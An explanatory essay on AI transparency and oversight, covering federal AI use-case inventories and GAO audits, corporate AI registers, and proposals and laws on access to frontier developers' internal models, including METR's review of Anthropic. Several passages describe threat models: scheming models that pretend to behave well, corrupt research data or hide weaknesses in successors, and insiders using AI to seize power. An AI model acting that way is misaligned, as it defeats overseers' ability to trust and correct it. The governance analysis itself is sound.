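| Inventory | Uses reported |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 |
| 2023 | roughly 720 |
| 2024, counted in December | 1,757 |
| 2024, counted again in January 2025 | 2,133 |
| 2025 | 3,611 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the growth in the latest year as 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. Both are right. The first compares 2025 with the December count, and the second with the later count in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. (The 2023 figure in the table is an estimate, based on Brookings' finding that the 2025 total was five times as large.)

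Neither figure shows how much more AI the government is using, because the rules on what to report keep changing. NASA listed 390 uses in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the latest jump reflected no major change in what the agency did. It had started to include research projects that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total grew by a factor of

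(3,611 − 425) ÷ (2,133 − 18) ≈ 1.51,

or about 51% instead of 69%.

The total also includes planned and retired uses. Of the 3,611 uses, agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 and had retired about 9%, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the rest were still in development or on order.

### An example entry

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what agencies may have to report. The basic fields include the name, stage of development and purpose of an AI use, the data behind it, and whether the agency bought or built it. If a use is both deployed and high-impact, the agency must also fill in nine fields about testing and safeguards.

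Here is part of an invented entry for a tool that helps a tax agency choose which returns to audit.

| Field | Answer | Level of view |
|---|---|---|
| Name and stage | Audit selection model, deployed | That it exists |
| Problem to solve | Auditors miss returns that understate income | What it is for |
| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100 for each return | What it is for |
| Tested before deployment? | Yes | Risk findings, barely |
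| Potential impacts | May pick out honest taxpayers in some groups more often | Risk findings, in part |
| Data | Results of past audits | Technical detail, in part |
| Link to code | None, because the code is not public | Technical detail, missing |

A reader learns that the tool exists and what it is for, but not much about its risks. The agency has to state whether it tested the tool but doesn't have to report the results, so it could truthfully answer "yes" after a test that went badly. The description of potential impacts is more useful, but its value depends on how frank the agency is.

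The entry also has no version number, so the agency could retrain the model on different data without changing any of its answers in the inventory. OMB does not ask which other AI systems use the scores. If a second tool froze the refunds of everyone who scored above 90, a reader of the two entries might not realise that the tools were connected.

Much of the risk information disappears if the agency decides the tool isn't high-impact. The agency might argue that a human auditor makes the decision and that the score is only one consideration. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an AI system is a principal basis for a decision. She said it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the process at all.

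Agencies have an incentive to read the definition narrowly, because the label brings extra work. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't a principal basis for a decision. But 85% of the higher-risk uses that Brookings could match kept their status. A bigger problem is that the entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack at least some of the required risk information.

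### What the auditors could check

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 2022 lists. Of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed, 20 had reported uses of AI, but only five of those had supplied all the required information for every entry.

Thirteen agencies had left required fields empty, such as the stage of development or the office responsible. Nine had entered a stage that wasn't a permitted answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, wrote "FDA approved", because none of the options fitted and there was no "other". Nine agencies had listed a total of 277 research projects that the rules excluded. Four had listed some uses twice, and two had included software that they later decided wasn't AI. The State Department removed 15 entries for that reason.

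Some of these are clerical errors, but others reflect uncertainty about what belongs on the list. State Department officials had included research projects because they expected the projects to go into use. That was against the rules, but a reviewer would probably rather hear about such a project early. The line between research and use has continued to cause trouble. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy and NASA listed fewer uses in 2024 after a clarification of what counted as research.

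The five agencies with complete entries had very short lists: six uses at the National Science Foundation, five at the Social Security Administration, four at the Department of Justice, three at the Office of Personnel Management and one at the Department of Education. These 19 uses were about 1.5% of the total. By January 2025 the Department of Justice alone listed 240. Some of that increase must reflect new uses and new rules, but GAO's finding that the department's four entries were complete did not show that it had only four uses. Auditors have to look outside the list to find a missing system, which is harder than spotting an empty field.

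GAO did look outside the list when it audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's inventory grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and at least a tenth of the entries did not name all the business units involved, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

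GAO also found one entry that covered three uses. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had begun using it to find returns that might break the rules. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affected different taxpayers and might carry different risks. GAO has the better argument, because a risk assessment for one use may not cover another. Boeing kept the name MCAS when it extended the software to low speeds, and its old safety analysis no longer covered what the software did.

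Staff cuts in 2025 made the list harder to maintain. The IRS suspended its quality reviews and began accepting entries with only a name, contacts and a business unit. Its officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. That was sensible, because a reviewer who knows that a system exists can at least call its owner, if someone has time to do so.

An agency can also fail to produce a list at all. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than five years after Trump's order. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business programmes, the agency's officials could not determine why it had published nothing earlier, citing missing documents and staff turnover among those responsible. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for the inventory.

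### AI inside purchased services

The IRS had omitted some systems from its inventory because it didn't know they used AI. For example, it paid a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics, and IRS officials told GAO they had not been aware that ID.me was using AI. Procurement staff explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants, not the technology the supplier will use.

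By May 2025 the procurement office had not tried to review all of its existing contracts for AI, and an official said thousands of documents remained unexamined. A search for the term "AI" would miss contracts that don't contain it. GAO pointed out that the IRS already owned software, listed in its AI inventory, that could use AI to search the full text of contracts.

Office software poses a different problem because so many people use it. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each reported giving a major AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. OMB lists 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, that an agency may report once, no matter how many of its offices do them. This is reasonable, because if every office filed a separate entry for its meeting summaries,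 a reviewer would have trouble finding the entry for the tool that selects people for tax audits.

But one entry can cover very different uses. Suppose most of those employees use the chatbot to tidy up emails, while one office uses it to decide which benefit claims to refuse. OMB's rules would require a separate entry for the second use because it is high-impact, but the agency would file one only if somebody in that office recognised it as a new use. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds the estimated number of licences for each common use, which indicates the scale but not what people are doing.

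### Uses that agencies keep secret

The law exempts the Department of Defense from the inventory. The department's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) said it was still identifying uses that might affect rights or safety. But the public list need not include even the Gemini agents that Google supplies for unclassified work across the Pentagon. According to Brookings, the inventories also leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, deployed in other agencies.

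Some civilian uses are secret too. The IRS did not publish 65 of its 126 active uses because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research. Even its internal list was incomplete, because criminal investigators had left off some tools that gathered information online to help build cases. The investigators told GAO that OMB's earlier instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement.

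Their second reason deserves some weight, because a full inventory gathers information about sensitive systems in one place, where a single leak could expose all of it. GAO's answer was to put a brief, general entry on the main list and keep the details on a separate one. The agency's reviewers would then know that each tool existed without learning how investigators used it in a case.

OMB applies a similar rule to the public lists. If part of an entry is sensitive, agencies must remove that part and publish the rest. Agencies may not withhold information to hide a violation of the law or "to prevent embarrassment". A company could copy this rule for its internal list, but someone outside the project would need to judge whether the team was withholding information because it was sensitive or to protect itself.

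### New York City's missing list

New York City tried to make recommendations about its automated systems before it had listed them. In 2018 it set up a task force of officials and outside experts to advise on automated decision systems, software that helps the city decide things such as which school a child attends. An earlier version of the law would have made city agencies publish their source code. The version that passed created the task force but did not require agencies to give it information.

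The task force never got a full list of the city's systems. Its members and city officials also disagreed about what to count, because a broad definition could include ordinary spreadsheets. When the task force reported in November 2019, it could therefore give only general advice on how the city should assess a risky system. It could not say how many such systems the city had or which to examine first.

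The city later passed a law requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. Agencies can still disagree about definitions under such a law, but they have to report something in writing, and outsiders can then challenge specific omissions. GAO's audits have worked similarly.

### Lists inside companies

Guidance on inventories leaves companies a lot of freedom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a voluntary AI risk framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems and give this work resources in line with their risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, calls on companies to document the resources behind their AI systems, including data, tools, computers and people. Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard.

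Neither document requires a company to show its inventory to all staff. A company could follow both and keep the list in its compliance department, where it would help reviewers but not an engineer checking whether another team was building something that might interact with her work. Federal employees can look up their agency's published list on its website. A company worried about leaks could likewise give its staff a shorter version than its reviewers get.

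In 2025 and 2026 companies also began to adopt registers of AI agents. In November 2025 Microsoft announced Agent 365, a product that includes a register of a company's agents and is meant to find unapproved ones. Software can detect some undeclared agents because an agent usually needs an account and permission to open files or send messages.

Unlike OMB's form, a register that records those permissions could also help reviewers find dangerous pairs of agents. A company with 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for people to check. But a reviewer could search the register for agents that read email from strangers and agents that can send files outside the company, then look at those that pass information to each other. The permissions wouldn't show what each agent is for, so its owner would still have to explain that.

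It is hard to tell how much AI these lists miss. Surveys suggest that a lot of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, is in use, but the sponsors often sell a remedy. In 2024 Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn reported that 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells approved tools to employers. The figure also leaves out people who didn't use AI. Since 75% of the office workers surveyed did use it, the share of all respondents who brought their own was about

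0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 59%.

Even that isn't a measure of rule-breaking, because some of their employers had no rule or didn't mind.

In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on managing AI, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work. Some may have been using an approved tool and wanted credit for the result.

A company can get better evidence from its own records. It could compare its inventory with its payments to AI suppliers and with the AI services its computers connect to, then ask the owners of anything unlisted to explain it. It could also ask every supplier whether its service uses AI, which would have caught the identity checks at the IRS. None of this would reveal an employee who pastes a customer's file into a free chatbot on a personal phone. The company would have to rely on employees to report that, and they are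 more likely to do so if they expect an approved tool instead of a reprimand.

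## Proposals and laws on who should see a frontier developer's work

An inventory helps only the people who can read it. At a frontier developer, who has access matters most during internal deployment, when the company is using a model that outsiders may not know exists. In its August 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about who should get information about such models and how much they should get.

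### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described Microsoft's chatbot test in India, has made the best-known argument for telling the public. He set it out in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that built AGI to keep it secret for some months, with only leadership, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo knowing what it could do.

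At the time, he guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a new capability appearing inside a company and the public learning of it. He thought the gap would grow, because leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. He also thought secrecy would be easier than it was for Dragonfly or Maven, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

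Kokotajlo mainly worries that too few people would then judge the risks. A few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. They might have to decide whether a model that behaves well is only pretending, or whether to retrain it to be easier to monitor but less capable. People who have already approved a method want to believe that it worked. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended, run by people who believe it is safe.

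He would start by getting chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Reporting duties would then make the promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results. It would keep the weights secret but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise that document online without clearing their posts first.

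Kokotajlo thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The lower end is more believable. If each of the 10,000 researchers spent an hour a week on the models, they would do as much work as 250 people working full-time, or about eight times as much as 30 insiders. The outsiders would know less about how the company had trained the models, but it would still be a big improvement, and some of them would ask questions that nobody inside had thought of.

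Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because it also helps rivals. Published scores show competitors what is possible and help them raise money to copy it, and each researcher's account is another opportunity to distil the model. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway. He points out that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

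That analogy works better for foreign governments than for other American companies, which presumably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union did. His remedies also differ a lot in risk. Publishing test scores carries little risk, because a rival can learn very little from a score about how to achieve it. Giving 10,000 people access to an unreleased model is much riskier, and a company could publish its scores without doing that.

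Anthropic has so far not shut its staff out in the way Kokotajlo predicted. When the evaluator METR studied the company in 2026, it dated each unreleased model by the day the model became available to most employees, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of Anthropic's staff could therefore use at least some models that the public never got. But employees who use a model every day may still not know what its risk tests found.

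### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Kokotajlo also fears that the small group in charge of an AGI could use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning people might be tempted, for example if giving up control meant going on trial for reckless decisions they had made.

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this need by doing their work. One danger it identifies is exclusive access, in which a few insiders have AI far more capable than anyone else's and can use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Outsiders might not realise how far ahead these insiders were.

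Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes transparency about what a developer's systems can do, how the developer uses them and what rules the systems follow. Other companies, legislators and courts could then notice a dangerous lead while they still had time to respond. It also favours sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent groups, so that none has a monopoly.

However, people planning a coup are the least likely to report their activities honestly, so transparency rules would work better against leaders who drift towards abusing their power than against a real conspiracy. Catching conspirators would require information from a source they did not control, such as usage logs they could not edit. Sharing the strongest capabilities also carries a risk, because each additional group with access might misuse them.

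### A deployment team and a separate board

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) to limit how many people can use a model and to split the decision to use it between two groups. One group would be an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff, which would test each highly advanced model before anyone in the company put it to work. The team would look in particular for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped with AI research could corrupt the data or hide weaknesses in the next model. The team would also set up access controls and write a report on the test results.

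The report would go to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would question the team's assumptions and decide whether the company could use the model. If the board approved, it would also write a policy on who could use the model and for what. Stix and colleagues suggest filling the board with independent experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. For models that matter to national security, government officials could serve on the board instead.

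The policy would follow a need-to-know rule. Security researchers might have full access to a model while sales staff had little or none, and fewer people would have access as models became more capable. This is nearly the opposite of Kokotajlo's plan to let in 10,000 outsiders. But Stix and colleagues separate using a model from knowing about it. They would give cleared staff and some government agencies a written account of the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use began, so an employee could learn what the tests had found without being able to run the model.

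A board needs a decision to make, but internal deployment may not have a clear beginning. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model can move gradually from experiment into daily use while engineers keep retraining it, giving it tools and connecting it to other models. Each change may look minor, but a board that approved a model in January might be responsible for a very different one by March, much as MCAS changed substantially after Boeing's safety analysis. The company could require a new decision whenever a model gets a new tool or permission, but retraining is continuous, and somebody would have to decide how much retraining required a new decision.

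The overseeing board would also know only what the deployment team told it. The joint safety board at Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly learned about the India test from complaints about the chatbot. Stix and colleagues also admit that an outside board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, citing what happened to OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Altman. Mikita Balesni, a co-author of the paper, later joined OpenAI and was one of the three safety staff it fired in 2026.

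### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposes that they divide responsibility for risk into three parts, as banks and other large firms already do. The first line is the teams that build and run the systems, which manage the risks of their own work. The second is specialists in risk, compliance or safety, who set rules, advise the teams and check on them. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs.

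Under a rule that rewards must not depend on a model's reasoning trace, for example, the people building a training environment would be the first line and would have to keep the trace away from the scoring code. A safety team in the second line would write the rule and run an automated scan for violations. An auditor would then pick some environments, check whether the scan had covered them, and find out what the safety team had done about any faults. The auditor would need to notice if the scan had missed, say, a tenth of the environments, but would not need to design a better scan.

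Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they examine. In a second paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that such a function would give directors a more accurate idea of the risks, and that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. OpenAI's directors had only Altman's word that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. An internal auditor could have asked to see the three approvals.

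Schuett acknowledges that audit slows work down, that senior managers may capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practice. The last is probably the most serious problem for AI. An accountant who audits a bank has detailed standards to apply, but Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, even though her own employer, METR, would get much of the work. Cotra was writing about outside evaluators, but an internal auditor would have the same trouble. Auditors can establish that a company ran the test it promised to run, but they may be unable to tell whether the test measures anything useful.

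An audit would still have some value, because many of the failures at frontier developers have been simpler than scheming. For example, a flag switched off Anthropic's bioweapons filter for contractors, and an auditor would not need a theory of AI deception to find that.

### What companies promise their own staff

Two frontier developers have promised ordinary employees some view of their risk findings. One is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its safety commitments. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to share summaries of its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards with regular staff, after removing highly sensitive information. A smaller group would get a nearly complete version so they could raise technical concerns. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so these terms may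 have changed.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the internal safety advisory group's recommendations, again with limits on sensitive information. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focus more on informing governments when a model poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

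Anthropic's promise is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect. Anthropic promised to send the summaries out, whereas OpenAI employees have to ask, and they can't ask about a model they don't know exists. OpenAI could fix this by telling staff whenever the advisory group finishes a review, even if it used a code name for the model.

These are also voluntary policies, which the companies can rewrite. Employees have firmer rights where a law gives them some.

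### California's whistleblower law

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report serious dangers. Large frontier developers must provide these employees with an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. They must normally share the reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help directors who otherwise hear mostly from the chief executive.

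SB 53's definition leaves out most of a company's staff. Jack Poulson, the research scientist who resigned over Dragonfly, had no such responsibility, and neither did the engineer who discovered what the garment workers' video was for. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but a serious danger may be legal. However, the people SB 53 does protect are those most likely to have seen the results of risk tests.

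If they have seen them, that is. Kwon and Casper note that whistleblower protections depend on insiders recognising a problem, understanding that it matters to regulators and accepting the risk to their careers. A need-to-know rule can prevent the first of these. Suppose a test shows that a model is dangerous. Each person who sees the result has a 50% chance of grasping what it means, and anyone who does has a 20% chance of reporting it. That makes a 10% chance for each person who sees it. If 20 people see the result and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

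1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or about 88%.

If only three people see it, the chance is 27%. Now suppose a new law makes people twice as willing to report. With three people, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49, or about 49%,

which is still far below what 20 people would have achieved without the law. If nobody outside the project's management sees the result, the law makes no difference at all. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures don't mean much. But a legislature that protects whistleblowers without asking who can see the test results is strengthening only one part of the process.

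No whistleblower law would have helped GM's engineers report an ignition switch change they did not know about.

### Reports to regulators in California and New York

SB 53 also gives the state some information without relying on whistleblowers. Every quarter, a large frontier developer must send regulators a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

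Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in the law. It doesn't define "extensively", so a company can argue that its engineers are only experimenting. Regulators get summaries without the underlying test data and can't independently verify what the company tells them. A model can also change a lot in three months. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use. It also adds a register of frontier developers and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. But the register doesn't list the companies' internal models, and the act doesn't protect whistleblowers.

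One argument for these laws is that a company can't decide in secret what to tell the state and later deny having told it. A misleading summary is also a written record that a prosecutor or a former employee can compare with the facts. Whoever signs the summary therefore has a reason to ask questions around the company first, and the answers might include things that some of its managers didn't know.

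### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They also agree to make different people responsible for overseeing, managing and checking these risks. The code lists a head of internal audit as someone who could do the checking, a role that is essentially Schuett's third line.

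A company that signs the code must give European regulators two main documents: a general framework describing its procedures, and a report on each model's capabilities and detailed test results. The report is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model that stays inside the company, regulators would learn about the corporate policy and any serious incidents, but little else.

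The gap may be smaller than that. The AI Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and Kwon and Casper themselves think most models in regular internal use would qualify. If they are right, the company would seem to have to submit the detailed report as well. But the same passage exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research assistant is such a process, and regulators could reply that the assistant is building the next product. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, a developer's lawyers will probably decide how much it discloses in Europe about its internal models.

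### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside assessors can avoid some of these problems by reading the company's own documents instead of a summary. METR has gone furthest, with an early 2026 pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. METR could publish almost everything important to its conclusions.

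METR then spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor shortens the time anyone has to check either of them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work on the examination at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR interviewed about 15 employees.

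METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it covered measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so in that respect it had less access than in the pilot.

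Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, which would mean that a year's progress at the earlier rate now takes about nine months or four months. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

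They disagree partly because the question is hard, and perhaps also because each person has a limited view of the company. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That doesn't mean the whole company works 12 times faster, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power. METR could compare the researchers' impressions with the company's figures on computing power and staffing, so its small team may have had a better overall view of this one subject than most employees.

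### The public and private risk reports

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which differed from the public one on how much AI had accelerated the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as quoted by Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

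The factor of two matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses it. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the speed-up to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the rule. Cotra had not seen the unredacted evidence, but she thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by the time METR published its findings.

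METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. At that rate, progress that once took a year would take less than three days longer than at a speed-up of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

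Anthropic's public statement left out the doubt that bore on the threshold, though the company can fairly say that the statement matched its best estimate. Contradictory data from NASA's engineers similarly disappeared before reaching the top tier of a launch review. It is hard to see what trade secret the missing sentence would have revealed, since a rival could not learn how to speed up research from the words "possibly more than two". Cotra reports that, in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

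METR (2026) had found a different fault in the previous edition, the February report. In May, it judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. In both cases, an outsider with access to internal material found problems that a reader of the public report could not easily have found.

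### Redactions and the assessor's independence

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that a redaction mattered, and it published a table of what it had and had not been able to discuss. It wrote that readers still have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

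Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument for them is self-interested, but people who want AI development to slow down also have reason to agree with it, because publishing ways to do research faster would speed up every developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside assessors as the solution, because they see what the public can't and then share their evidence and conclusions.

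This works only if the assessor is independent and can choose what to examine. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that an auditor with legal powers would not face.

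Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The company may have had a good reason, but the public still doesn't know the split, which is one of the few measures of a developer's priorities that an outsider could verify with numbers.

The terms are improving in some ways. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't change their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限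 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members have company computers, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Access like that should help an assessor notice what nobody thought to mention in an interview. But if Anthropic's risk assessors can't see into a project, six people with nearly the same access can't either.

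Someone else could check the redacted evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting the assessment at all, but he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators might leak it, and few of them could judge the technical parts. A second assessor would be safer. Anthropic already uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and could let people with the right expertise read the same evidence and say publicly whether they agree with METR.
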